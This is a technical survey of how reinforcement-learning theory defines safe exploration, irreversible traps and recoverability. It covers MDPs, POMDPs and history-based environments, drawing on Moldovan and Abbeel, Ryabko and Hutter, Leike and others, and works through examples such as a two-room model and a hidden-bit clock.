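A delivery robot that always takes the fast route and is due back after 100 trips has a safety level of 37%. If its owner instead has a 1% chance of recalling it before each trip, it makes 99 trips on average, but its safety level is 50% because many recalls come early.

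Safety is a property of a whole policy here. At a safety level of 0.9, the robot can make ten fast trips and then stick to the safe route, because it has a 90.4% chance of surviving all ten. An eleventh fast trip would lower that chance to 89.5%, so a fast trip can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to argue that deleting dangerous states or actions isn't enough, in general, to guarantee safety.

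They also warn against replacing the agent's belief with a single average model, which can hide the risk of being trapped permanently. Suppose an agent in room A thinks it equally likely that the door from B never opens and that it opens on half of all tries. The average probability that the first try succeeds is 0.25, and in a model with p = 0.25 the agent is certain to return eventually if it keeps trying. Under its actual belief, the probability of returning is only 0.5, because there is a 0.5 chance that the door never opens.

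The return policy must also be the same for all the models the agent considers possible. If room B has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, a way back exists, but an agent that can't tell the exits apart has only an even chance of getting home.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently.

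The definition of δ-safety sets no deadline for the return, so if the agent knows that the door opens once in a billion tries, every policy in the two rooms is δ-safe for every δ. The definition also doesn't depend on rewards. In Version 1 with p = 0, where the reward is in B and the door never opens, the best policy crosses immediately, and the agent then has no chance of getting home whenever it is recalled.

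### Returnability

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes Moldovan and Abbeel's work as the only earlier work its authors knew of on learning safely when transitions are unknown and random. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* avoids this difficulty by assuming that every action a in state s leads to a single known state f(s, a). The agent doesn't know which states are safe, such as which parts of a map are too steep for a rover.

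Let H be a set of states to which the agent wants to be able to return, and let S be the states it may pass through. The states that can return to H in at most one step are

R(S, H) = H ∪ {s in S : some action a has f(s, a) in H}

Applying R again with the enlarged set in place of H adds the states that need two steps to return, and so on. The process ends with all the states from which the agent can return to H along a path inside S. The agent may enter a new state only if that state is safe, is one step from the states it already knows to be safe, and has a path back to them through safe states.

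Suppose a rover can drive only one way around a loop, from its base to a ridge, down into a valley and back to the base. The rover can return to the base in one step from the valley and in two from the ridge, so it is allowed to drive onto the ridge even though it can't reverse. If the valley turns out to be too steep, it is removed from S, and the ridge is no longer returnable, although it is as safe as before.

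When outcomes are random, the same action may lead to a state in H or to one outside it, and neither obvious extension of the formula works. If one possible outcome in H is enough, then jumping a pit counts as a way home even if the agent sometimes falls in. If every possible outcome must be in H, then A counts as reachable from room B only if p is 1, because a failed attempt leaves the agent in B.

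In a finite model, the agent can be certain of returning to H only if some set of states containing H has two properties. Until the agent reaches H, it can choose actions that never take it outside the set, and from every state in the set those actions give it some chance of eventually reaching H. The argument by repeated attempts then applies inside the set, whether or not the whole model is communicating. The two rooms have both properties for any p > 0. The pit jumper's route does not, because every jump risks a fall into the pit and the agent cannot get out.

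### What a one-in-a-billion chance does to the classes

The classes of MDP depend on which probabilities are exactly zero, so a tiny change in one probability can move an MDP from one class to another. In Version 2 with p = 0, room B is a trap. If its door instead opens with probability one in a billion on each try, the model is communicating, its diameter is a billion, and crossing to B is a value-preserving action in the sense of the previous section. But an agent that tries to leave B for a million steps has about a 0.1% chance of getting out.

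Suppose instead that the door never opens, but in either room there is a one-in-a-billion chance per step that a fire permanently destroys the building. The building will eventually burn down with certainty, just as the machine must eventually break, so the model is unichain and its optimal gain is 0 from every state. Room B is no longer a trap, and crossing to it preserves long-run value.

| Version 2 with | Class | Optimal gain from A and B | Best expected total over a million steps from A and B |
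|---|---|---|---|
| no way out of B | not weakly communicating | 1 and 0 | 1,000,000 and 0 |
| a one-in-a-billion way out of B | communicating | 1 and 1 | 1,000,000 and about 500 |
| no way out of B and a one-in-a-billion fire | unichain | 0 and 0 | about 999,500 and 0 |

An agent that acts for a million steps faces almost the same choice in all three rows, and it should stay out of B. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing a transition probability by ε changes the best expected total reward over T steps by at most about εT²/2. The result of a definition based on a fixed horizon therefore changes only gradually with the probabilities, but someone has to choose the horizon.

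We can't determine which row describes the real world by collecting more data. If a million steps pass without a fire, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about three in a million per step.

### One long run or the average of many

A definition based on expected reward averages over everything that might happen, whereas a single agent experiences only one sequence of events. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the two averages agree. (This sense concerns the rewards under a particular policy, unlike the senses of "ergodic MDP" in the second section.) The time average follows a single run forever:

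lim (T → ∞) of (1/T)·(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The ensemble average E[r_t] instead averages the reward at a single step t over infinitely many runs. The strong form of their definition requires the two averages to be equal at every step, with probability 1. The asymptotic form requires only that the ensemble average approach the time average as t grows.

They prove that rewards are asymptotically ergodic if the policy produces a finite Markov chain that has only one recurrent class and is aperiodic, so it doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The probability of being in each state then approaches a long-run value that is the same from any start, so E[r_t] approaches a number ρ. In the long run, a single run spends the same fraction of its time in each state, so its average reward also approaches ρ. For the strong form, they assume that every state is in the one recurrent class and that the starting state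 is drawn from the long-run probabilities. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since constant rewards are always ergodic.

A fixed cycle can prevent the ensemble average from settling. Suppose every agent starts in room A and alternates between a room that gives a reward of 1 and a room that gives 0. Each agent has a time average of 1/2, but the ensemble average alternates between 1 and 0 because all the agents are in the same room at every step.

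If the delivery robot always takes the fast route, its rewards are asymptotically ergodic, even though Baumann and colleagues list absorbing failures, such as the robot's destruction, among the things that break ergodicity. The theorem applies because the robot has a single recurrent class, {destroyed}, and no cycle, so both the ensemble average and the time average end up at 0. The rewards are not ergodic under the strong definition, because the ensemble average on the first trip is 89 points and the time average is 0.

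If a robot takes the fast route once and the safe route on every later trip, its time average is 80 points per trip with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01. The ensemble average after the first trip is 79.2, which is not the long-run average of any robot, so these rewards are not ergodic in either sense. A policy with a small risk of ruin can therefore fail the asymptotic test, while one that makes ruin certain passes it.

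We don't need reward ergodicity to choose between the two routes. The fast route looks better only if we compare the expected reward from a single trip, 89 points against 80, which leaves out the effect of destruction on later trips. The expected long-run average is 0 for the fast route and 80 for the safe one, so an agent that maximises this average takes the safe route. Baumann and colleagues present the example as a warning about short-term averages.

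Their coin-tossing game is a better argument for looking at single runs. A player starts with 100 and bets a fraction α of their wealth on each toss, winning 50% of the bet on heads and losing 40% on tails. Betting everything maximises expected wealth, which grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player who does this loses about 5% per toss.

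After 100 tosses, the expected wealth is about 13,000 and the median is about 0.5. Only 14% of players are ahead, and the average is large because a few players are extremely rich. Betting a quarter of wealth on each toss gives the fastest typical growth, about 0.6% per toss. A longer horizon doesn't help here, since maximising expected wealth favours betting everything however many tosses remain.

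The game has no absorbing state either, because a player who bets everything always has something left and can win back what was lost, though recovery isn't certain. With wealth as the state, there are infinitely many states, and the player's wealth drifts downward much as the walker with u = 0.6 drifts outward.

### A gamble with a permanent result

Suppose an agent must choose once between two options. The first gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. The second gives either 1 at every step forever or 0 at every step forever, with equal probability. Both have an expected long-run average reward of 0.5, so both preserve long-run value under Kosoy's definition. If the immediate reward for choosing is the same for both, both are also optimal at every discount factor.

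Half of the agents that gamble end up in a state where they get nothing forever. That state is a trap, because entering it lowers the best achievable value from 0.5 to 0. Gambling doesn't count as destroying value, because the equally likely good outcome raises the value by the same amount. The agent also has no expected regret. If the probability of the good outcome were 51%, refusing the gamble would be the action that destroys long-run value under Kosoy's definition.

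Reward ergodicity does distinguish the options. The ensemble average of the gamble is 0.5 at every step, but the time average of any single run is 1 or 0. A comparison with a coin that the agent tosses again at every step shows exactly what the test detects:

| Option | Expected reward at each step | Possible rewards at each step | Long-run average of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain payment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
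| New toss at every step | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| One toss forever | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

The last two options have the same distribution of rewards at each step and differ only in whether bad luck lasts. Only the last option is non-ergodic, because its single toss never averages out over time as the new tosses do.

Non-ergodicity alone doesn't determine what the agent should choose, because the gamble's time average is random and comparing it with a certain 0.5 requires some attitude to risk. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) observe that research on agents that keep learning indefinitely has almost always judged long-run performance by its mean, and they propose measures that take more of the distribution into account.

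One measure they consider is conditional value-at-risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes. If we apply it to the long-run average, the gamble is worth 0 when we count the worst half of outcomes and 1/3 when we count the worst three quarters. The certain payment is worth 0.5 in both cases. The two options are equal only if we count every outcome.

A measure of this kind is harder to use while the agent is running. Rojas and Lee require that an agent with finite memory be able to compute its risk measure from observations over a finite interval. After taking the gamble, an agent observes only 1s or only 0s, so its rewards look as certain as a fixed payment. It can account for the risk only before the toss, and only if it already knows that the result will be permanent.

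## What changes when the agent cannot see the state?

Every definition so far assumes that the agent sees which state it is in. An agent that has to infer its state can also lose its knowledge of the state, and in some models it can never get that knowledge back.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. After each action a leads to a new state s′, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). The agent remembers its actions and observations.

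Authors differ on whether the agent also sees its rewards. In an MDP this makes no difference to an agent that knows the model, because it can work out its expected reward from the state and the action. In a POMDP a visible reward is one more observation, and some traps exist only if the rewards are hidden.

### Beliefs as states

An agent that knows the model can summarise its whole history in a belief state b, which gives the probability b(s) of each hidden state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into

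b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / (probability of o, given b and a)

The current belief determines the probabilities of all future observations, and the expected reward of an action is Σ_s b(s) · r(s, a). A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP. However, the space of beliefs is uncountable, as Fernández-Gaucherand, Arapostathis and Marcus point out in *On the Average Cost Optimality Equation and the Structure of Optimal Policies*. From one starting belief the agent can reach only countably many others, but often infinitely many, so theorems about finite MDPs don't automatically apply.

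Suppose the agent in the two-room example is in the dark and can only push east or west. Pushing east takes it from A to B and does nothing in B. Pushing west takes it from B to A with probability p and does nothing in A. The agent can't feel whether it has moved. After n pushes west from B, it is still in B with probability (1 − p)^n, so each of these pushes produces a new belief. Pushing east once makes the agent sure that it is in B, but after that it can never again be sure that it is in A. The agent's beliefs therefore don't all communicate, even though the two rooms do.

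Being unable to return to a belief does not necessarily harm the agent. It does no harm in Version 2, where the reward is in A. An agent that starts in B and keeps pushing west loses 1/p in total, just as it would if it could see the state, because being almost certainly in A is nearly as good as being certainly there.

### The clock

In the next example, a hidden bit, 0 or 1, normally flips at every step. The agent can either guess the bit, which earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise, or nap, which earns 0 and gives the bit a 1/2 chance of not flipping at that step. The agent observes nothing, not even its rewards.

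An agent that knows the first bit can keep count and guess right at every step, for an average of 1. If it naps once, it no longer knows whether the bit has flipped, and its belief becomes (1/2, 1/2). A later flip only swaps the two probabilities, and another nap averages them, so the belief never changes again. Every later guess has an even chance of being right, so the long-run average is at most 1/2.

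| Probability that the bit is 0 | After a guess | After a nap | Best expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The belief (1/2, 1/2) is absorbing in the belief MDP, and it is a trap for an agent that knew the bit. This trap does not show up under any definition based on the hidden states. The hidden MDP is recurrent, which is the strictest class. Its diameter is 1, and the span would be 0 if the agent could see the bit.

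The clock still works, and the agent's belief takes its whole history into account, but the clock changed in a way that the agent could not observe. A trap can therefore consist entirely of lost information. A ship's navigator who lets the only chronometer run down is in a similar position, since winding it gets it running again but does not recover the correct time.

The averages in the table are expectations. After a nap, an agent that guesses 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on is either right forever or wrong forever. This is the permanent gamble from the previous section, except that the agent never learns the result. If it tosses a coin for each guess instead, its average is 1/2 in every run.

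The agent can suffer such a loss without napping if it starts with a false belief. If the first bit is 0 but the agent is certain it is 1, the agent guesses wrong at every step while expecting to earn 1 each time. The belief MDP cannot represent this mistake because it treats the initial belief as correct.

If the agent can see its rewards, its first guess after a nap shows what the bit was, and it can keep count again. By napping, it loses that step's reward and, on average, half of the next one, 1.5 in total. The three beliefs in the table now communicate, so the trap is gone, although the hidden states, transitions and rewards have not changed.

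### Hidden states say little about the gain

*On Near Optimality of the Set of Finite-State Controllers* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2008) describes a process that cycles through four states, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1. At each step, the process stays in state 1 or 3 with probability 1/2, but it always moves on from states 2 and 4. The agent cannot tell state 1 from state 3, or state 2 from state 4. It chooses between two actions, a and b, which don't affect the movement. Choosing a in state 1 or b in state 3 costs 1, and every other choice costs 0. The agent does not see the costs.

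An agent that knows the starting state can track the process around the loop and never incurs a penalty. If states 1 and 3 are equally likely at the start, the agent sees every move but never learns which half of the loop it is in. The process spends two thirds of its time in states 1 and 3, and the agent chooses wrongly there half the time, so its average penalty is 1/3 per step. This happens even though the process is recurrent and has no fixed cycle.

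This model has beliefs with different gains but no trap, because an agent that knows its state can't lose that knowledge. It would have a trap if some action sometimes moved the process half a loop forward without the agent noticing.

An example that Yu and Bertsekas take from Loren Platzman shows the opposite case. The process never moves between its two hidden states, so they don't communicate. The agent can either guess the state, which earns a reward of 1 that it doesn't see if the guess is right, or look, which earns nothing but shows the correct state with some probability above 1/2. The optimal gain is still 1 from every belief, because the agent can look less and less often and, as the looks accumulate, its guesses are almost always right.

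The total loss, however, has no upper limit. Suppose each look is right with probability 0.8, and the agent starts with no idea of the state. It looks until one answer leads the other by a fixed number, and then guesses that answer from then on. With the best choice of lead, the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the state is as follows:

| Steps | Best lead | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
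| 1,000 | 5 | about 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 18 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 15 | about 26 |

In a finite MDP with constant optimal gain, the optimal bias always has a finite span. Here the gain is also constant, but the extra total reward from knowing the state at the start grows without limit, so no finite bias can describe it.

No deterministic policy that depends only on the belief is optimal. If such a policy guesses at some uncertain belief, the guess doesn't change the belief, so the agent repeats the same guess forever and may always be wrong. If the policy has the agent look whenever it is uncertain, the agent never earns anything. The agent can reach a gain of 1 by scheduling its looks by time, or by looking at random with a probability that shrinks towards zero, without reaching it, as the agent becomes more certain.

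Yu and Bertsekas contrast POMDPs with finite MDPs, where the structure of the transitions largely determines whether the gain is constant. For POMDPs, they write that the gain's dependence on the initial belief is "not yet fully understood".

### Getting lost knowledge back

One way to rule out information traps is to ensure that the agent can always relearn what it needs to know. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, call a POMDP connected if, for every pair of hidden states, some strategy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. This applies the definition of communicating to the hidden states. They state, without proof, that in a connected POMDP the best average reward is the same from every belief.

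The clock is connected, so it would be a counterexample to this statement if rewards were hidden. The statement holds because their agent's history includes its rewards as well as its actions and observations. An agent that sees its rewards can assume it is in a particular state, follow the best strategy for that state, and check whether it earns as much as it should. If it earns too little, it can act at random for a while and try again. Because the hidden states are connected, every attempt has some chance of starting from the assumed state.

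Their learner doesn't know the model and has no reset button, so it uses what they call a homing strategy. Let H_E(B) be the expected belief after k actions of the strategy H, starting from belief B. The strategy is an (ε, k)-approximate reset if for every two beliefs B₁ and B₂

‖H_E(B₁) − H_E(B₂)‖₁ ≤ ε

where the left side adds up the differences in probability over all hidden states. Such a strategy brings the agent close to one fixed belief wherever it started, though not to any particular state. Running it ℓ times in a row reduces ε to ε^ℓ, so ten runs of a reset with ε = 1/2 reduce it to about 0.001.

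Even-Dar and colleagues prove that acting at random is an approximate reset in every connected POMDP, if the agent sometimes skips an action. Without skipping, two copies of a process that alternates between two states would never be in the same state at the same time if they started in different ones. In the clock, if the agent makes or skips a guess with equal probability, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 afterwards, whatever it was before.

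The learner homes, tries a strategy for t steps, and homes again, with t growing over time. The homing time between runs grows only as the logarithm of t. For example, if one crude reset takes 100 steps, about 2,000 steps of homing reduce ε to one in a million. When t is a million, homing takes up only 0.2 per cent of the learner's time. In any connected POMDP, the learner's average reward approaches the optimum with probability 1.

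After each reset, the learner treats its history as empty. In the clock, this loses little reward when rewards are visible, because the first guess of each run reveals the bit. When rewards are hidden, the same procedure would make an agent that knew the bit discard that knowledge and earn about 1/2 per step from then on. Homing always returns the agent to the same state of ignorance, so it is useful only if the agent can learn again from there.

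Other work also relies on visible rewards. Ryabko and Hutter call a POMDP ergodic if its hidden states meet their condition for an ergodic MDP, which the clock's do. But Ryabko and Hutter's agent perceives its rewards, as does the agent in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), so neither paper's results on recovery in POMDPs cover the clock with hidden rewards. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) makes the reward a known function r(o) of the observation o, so an agent that sees o always knows what it has earned.

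### Knowledge that never lasts

Much of the literature on average costs assumes that the agent cannot see its costs, and so relies on other conditions for a constant gain. *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2023) reviews several of these conditions. Most ensure that the agent's knowledge of its state fades no matter what the agent does.

Hsu, Chuang and Arapostathis proposed one of these conditions in 2006. It applies to an agent that starts from the best possible belief b* and acts optimally for a discount factor close to 1. Within k₀ steps, with probability at least ε, the agent must reach a belief that gives every hidden state a probability above ε, so that it can rule none of them out. The same k₀ and ε must work for all discount factors close enough to 1.

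A short argument shows why this makes the gain constant. Let V(b) be the best discounted total reward from belief b, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let u be the best of the unsure beliefs. The agent earns at most k₀ before it has its chance of becoming unsure, so

V(b*) ≤ k₀ + ε·V(u) + (1 − ε)·V(b*), and so V(b*) − V(u) ≤ k₀/ε

Since u gives every hidden state a probability above ε, we can write it as a mixture of any belief b, with weight ε, and some other belief, with weight 1 − ε. An agent that learned which of the two applied could do no worse than one that did not. Therefore

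V(u) ≤ ε·V(b) + (1 − ε)·V(b*), and so V(b*) − V(b) ≤ k₀/ε²

The best belief is therefore worth at most k₀/ε² more than any other, however patient the agent is. Because this total difference is bounded, it vanishes in the long-run average. The clock does not meet the condition, because an agent that knows the bit and never naps stays certain forever.

The same authors give a stronger condition that is easier to check, which requires every hidden state to have at least a certain positive probability after some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent has done and seen. This excludes models in which the agent can make the state known, for instance by replacing a worn machine with a new one. Hsu and Arapostathis, in *A Note on Some New Results on the Ergodic Control*, report that an earlier assumption for the existence of an optimal policy fails for an important class of machine-maintenance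 problems, and propose a modified version.

Platzman's 1980 conditions include reachability, detectability and subrectangularity. Subrectangularity roughly means that the states an agent might be in after an observation don't depend on where it started. The clock violates this too, because after one flip the bit is always the opposite of its starting value.

Demirci and colleagues use a single number. For a finite set of hidden states it is

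K = α·(3 − 2δ) / 2

Here α is the largest total difference, summed over all next states, between the next-state probabilities from two states under the same action, so it lies between 0 and 2. The number δ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. It is 1 if observations reveal nothing about the state and 0 if some pair of states never produces the same observation. If K < 1, the optimal average cost is the same from every starting belief.

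For the clock, α = 2 and δ = 1, so K = 1 and the condition just fails. Suppose the clock also misses each tick with probability 0.01 when the agent is awake. Then α = 1.96 and K = 0.98, so the gain must be constant. It is 1/2 from every belief, because the missed ticks eventually erase all knowledge of the bit. Every agent ends up in what was the trap, so the starting belief no longer affects the gain, much as certain ruin made the breaking machine weakly communicating.

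Knowing the bit still helps for a while. If the clock misses each tick with probability m, the knowledge adds 1/(4m) to the total reward, which is 25 for m = 0.01 and 250 million for m = one in a billion. Over the first million steps of the more reliable clock, an agent that knows the bit earns about 999,500, and one that doesn't earns about 500,000. Napping does not lower either agent's long-run gain.

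Better sensors reduce δ, which makes K larger. This fits a condition that works through forgetting, though it is odd if we want the agent to recover lost knowledge. If α is below 2/3, the condition holds whatever the agent observes.

Yu and Bertsekas prove, in the other direction, that if the optimal gain is constant, then for any small margin there is a policy that comes within that margin of the optimum from every initial belief. The policy uses only a fixed number of the most recent actions and observations and a repeating step counter. The proof relies on the fact that a fixed policy's expected reward from a mixed belief is the average of its expected rewards from the individual states. Suppose a policy comes within a small margin of the optimal gain from the belief that all n states are equally likely. It can't exceed the optimal gain from any state, so it can't fall short by more than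 n times that margin from any state. The policy is therefore nearly optimal from every state, and the agent can forget everything and restart it at regular intervals with little loss. If old knowledge remains valuable forever, as the first bit does in the clock, the gain cannot be constant.

| Source | Does the agent see its rewards or costs? | Condition or result |
|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and colleagues | yes | connected hidden states give a constant gain |
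| Hsu, Chuang and Arapostathis | not required | constant gain if the best-informed agent soon becomes unsure |
| Demirci and colleagues | not required | constant gain if K < 1 |
| Yu and Bertsekas | not required | a constant gain makes a limited memory nearly sufficient |

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

In a finite MDP, efficient algorithms can determine whether an agent can reach a target with positive probability, with probability 1, or with a probability above some threshold such as 0.9. When the state is hidden, some of these questions are much harder than others.

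Deciding whether the agent can reach the target with positive probability remains easy. If the graph of hidden states has a path from the start to the target, the agent can choose the actions along that path without seeing the state and have some chance of arriving.

Whether the agent can reach the target with probability 1 depends only on which hidden states are still possible, not on the exact belief. A model with N hidden states has 2^N − 1 sets of possible states, or 1,023 for ten states and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. An algorithm can search for a collection of these sets that the agent can stay inside while keeping some chance of reaching the target from every hidden state that is still possible. The argument by repeated attempts from the previous section then applies, because the number of sets is finite. The search always ends, though it can be very slow.

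No algorithm can correctly decide, for every POMDP, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that this problem is undecidable. Their proof uses models in which the agent observes nothing, so a plan is a list of actions. An algorithm can go through all lists of length one, then length two, and so on, computing the probability that each succeeds. This search eventually finds a list that exceeds the threshold if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and no algorithm can detect this in every case.

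Approximation doesn't help, because the problem remains undecidable even if we know in advance that either some plan succeeds with probability above 0.99 or every plan succeeds with probability below 0.01. Madani, Hanks and Condon prove similar results for avoiding a set of states and for earning an average reward above a threshold. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level is the probability with which the agent must be able to get home, so no algorithm can check in general whether the agent meets it when states are hidden.

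Whether a choice leads into a trap is also undecidable. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The second leads into a POMDP of the kind just described, where reaching the target earns 1 per step forever and everything else earns nothing. If a good plan exists, the best expected average reward behind the second door is above 0.99, and otherwise it is below 0.01. The second door is therefore a trap exactly when no good plan exists, which no algorithm can determine for every such POMDP.

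An algorithm can still settle individual cases, and the clock example takes only a few lines. A deadline makes all these questions decidable because it limits the agent to finitely many possible histories. With two actions, two observations and fifty steps, there are already about 10³⁰ histories.

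## How is recoverability defined when no state ever recurs?

A history-based environment is defined without states. At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward. The environment is a rule that gives the probability ν(e_t | h, a_t) of each percept, where h is the whole history of earlier actions and percepts. MDPs and POMDPs are special cases in which most of the history doesn't affect this probability.

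Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the agent observes nothing and, at each step, answers "prime" or "composite" for the step's number. It receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. No finite set of states can describe this environment, because the primes follow no repeating pattern. The agent is never in the same situation twice, because each history is one step longer than the one before. Yet no mistake does lasting damage, because the agent can start answering correctly after any number of wrong answers.

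*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) similarly describes the real world as one where people can't revisit their past and their latest observations leave out much of what matters. Because an agent in such a world can't return to an earlier state, the definitions base recoverability on whether it can regain the value it has lost.

### Catching up with an agent that made no mistakes

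Ryabko and Hutter compare two agents in the same environment. The first acts optimally from the start. The second takes arbitrary actions up to step k and only then learns how the environment works. An environment is value-stable if the second agent can always catch up with the first, apart from a loss that is small compared with k.

Formally, there must be a fixed sequence of benchmark rewards whose average approaches the best possible long-run average. We can think of them as the expert's expected rewards. For every k and every history before step k, there must then be a policy p such that, for all n and every ε > 0,

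P(R*(k, n) − R_p(k, n) > d(k, ε) + nε | history) ≤ φ(n, ε)

Here R*(k, n) is the sum of the benchmark rewards from step k to step k + n, and R_p(k, n) is what the latecomer earns over the same steps.

The term d(k, ε) allows for the loss from past mistakes. It must grow more slowly than k, so that d(k, ε)/k shrinks to zero. The term nε allows for bad luck after step k. An agent that plays perfectly from then on can still fall behind the benchmark by chance, but we can make the shortfall per step as small as we like.

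The function φ limits how often the latecomer exceeds this allowance. For each ε, φ(1, ε), φ(2, ε) and so on must have a finite sum. If the probabilities of infinitely many events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them happen, so the latecomer eventually stays within the allowance for good. Failure probabilities of 1/n² would be small enough, since they add up to about 1.64, but probabilities of 1/n would not. Because φ also can't depend on the history, the later rewards must meet the same standard of reliability after every mistake.

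In Version 2 of the two-room example, where the reward is in A, the benchmark is 1 at every step. With p = 0.01, a latecomer in B loses 1 for each try at the door, and the probability of needing more than m tries is 0.99^m. If we set d = 0 and ε = 0.1, the failure probabilities add up to a finite total of about 1,000, so the environment is value-stable without any allowance for past mistakes. Ryabko and Hutter prove the same for every finite communicating MDP, which they call ergodic. If p = 0, the latecomer in B falls behind by 1 at every step and eventually exceeds any allowance with ε below 1, so the environment isn't value-stable. Version 1 with p = 0 is value-stable, because the reward is in B and an agent in A needs only one step to reach it.

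### Recovery that takes as long as the mistake

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) distinguish the ability to recover from the ability to recover quickly. They call an environment recoverable if, after any history that can occur, some policy achieves the best upper long-run average with probability 1. "Upper" means that the agent's average must come close to the optimum again and again, but may drop in between.

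They illustrate the difference with an endless row of slot machines numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each machine pays 1 with its own fixed probability. The agent can play the current machine, move up to the next one, or move down. Moving pays nothing. The best machines may lie further and further up the row, so the expert may have to keep climbing forever. But the expert can climb so slowly that by step t it has climbed no higher than machine √t.

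Suppose that moving down always takes the agent straight to machine 0. After k arbitrary steps, a latecomer can move down once and then climb to wherever the expert is, which takes about √k steps. The delay is about 100 steps after 10,000 bad steps, or 1% of the time already wasted, and 0.1% after a million bad steps. The environment is value-stable because this fraction shrinks to zero as k grows.

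Now suppose that moving down takes the agent only one machine lower, that machine 0 always pays and that the others never do. An agent that has climbed for k steps needs k steps to get back to machine 0. It can always recover, so the environment is recoverable, but the loss grows in proportion to k, so the environment isn't value-stable.

Ryabko and Hutter show why a learner needs the requirement on d(k, ε), even though both agents get back in the end. In their plain environment, action a always gives a reward of 1 and action b always gives 0. They also define a variant for each s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which b gives a reward of 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a altogether. An agent that knows which variant it is in can always get to the reward of 2, in about as many steps as it has already taken.

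A learner that has taken action a 1,000 times must take action b 1,001 times in a row to find out whether it is in one of the first thousand variants. If it is in the plain environment, its average reward drops to about 0.5. Another 100,000 steps of a would bring the average back to 0.99, but the next test would need more than 101,000 steps of b. A learner that stops testing earns at most 1 per step in some variant where it could have earned 2. So no policy achieves the best long-run average in all these environments.

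For any countable class of value-stable environments, by contrast, Ryabko and Hutter construct a single policy that achieves the best long-run average in each. For recoverable environments they prove the weaker result that a policy can achieve the best upper average, as the learner above does when its average swings between 0.5 and nearly 1. Value-stability isn't necessary for learning, though. If we leave out the plain environment, some policy succeeds in all the variants, because testing b always leads to higher reward eventually.

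The 2008 paper also covers environments where a mistake can permanently lower the best achievable long-run average reward. It defines the worst-case optimal value as the lowest level to which that best average can fall, over all possible histories. In the example of the building of a hundred rooms, the best room gives a reward of 0.3 per step, and nothing leads back to room A, which gives 1. The worst-case optimal value is therefore 0.3. An agent meets the corresponding standard if it averages at least 0.3, so it can leave room A on its first step and still succeed. The standard measures what the agent can still achieve after any mistake and gives it no reason to avoid the trap.

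### The effective horizon

Leike and colleagues define recoverability for agents that discount future rewards. A discount function gives the reward at step t a weight γ_t, and these weights have a finite sum. Let Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + … be the weight still to come at step t. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of that weight:

H_t(ε) = the smallest k for which Γ_{t+k} / Γ_t < ε

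The horizon is constant under the usual geometric weights γ_t = γ^t. If γ is 0.99, 99% of the agent's remaining weight always falls in the next 459 steps. With weights e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike and colleagues suggest as an alternative, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to √t, so the agent becomes more patient over time.

Let V*(h) be the best expected discounted reward after history h, divided by Γ_t so that earning 1 forever is worth 1. An environment is recoverable in their sense if

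sup over π of | E_{π*}[V*(h_t)] − E_π[V*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞

where π* is the optimal policy and h_t is the history before step t. One agent follows π* from the start. The other follows the policy π that does the most damage up to step t, and a different π may do the most damage for each t. We then compare the best that the two can expect from step t onwards. Rewards that they have already missed don't count.

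The condition uses an absolute value because a discounting agent can be short-sighted. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 can earn 0.3 per step by staying where it is, or earn 1 once by crossing to a room that gives no reward ever again. Crossing is worth 0.5 and staying forever is worth 0.3, so the optimal policy crosses. Its V* is then 0, while an agent that stayed still has a V* of 0.5. The condition fails, and the optimal policy earns 0.3 less undiscounted reward than staying would on every step after that.

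In Version 2 with p > 0, V* is 1 in room A. In room B, the agent loses 1 − γ of normalised value on the current step and is still in B with probability 1 − p. Under geometric discounting the normalised loss L therefore satisfies

L = (1 − γ) + γ(1 − p)·L, and so L = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 0.01, this is 0.50 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.9999. The most damaging policy crosses to B and stays there, so the difference between the two agents approaches L and doesn't shrink any further. The MDP therefore fails the condition even though it is communicating. It would fail even if the door opened on every try, because losing one step always reduces the value by 1 − γ. Leike and colleagues note that a fixed horizon makes their condition very strong. A row of slot machines with no walking in between satisfies it, because the agent's actions don't affect what it can earn next.

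If the horizon grows, the hundred tries at the door take up less and less of it:

| Discount weights | Step t | Steps that hold 99% of the remaining weight | Loss from being in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | any | 459 | 0.50 |
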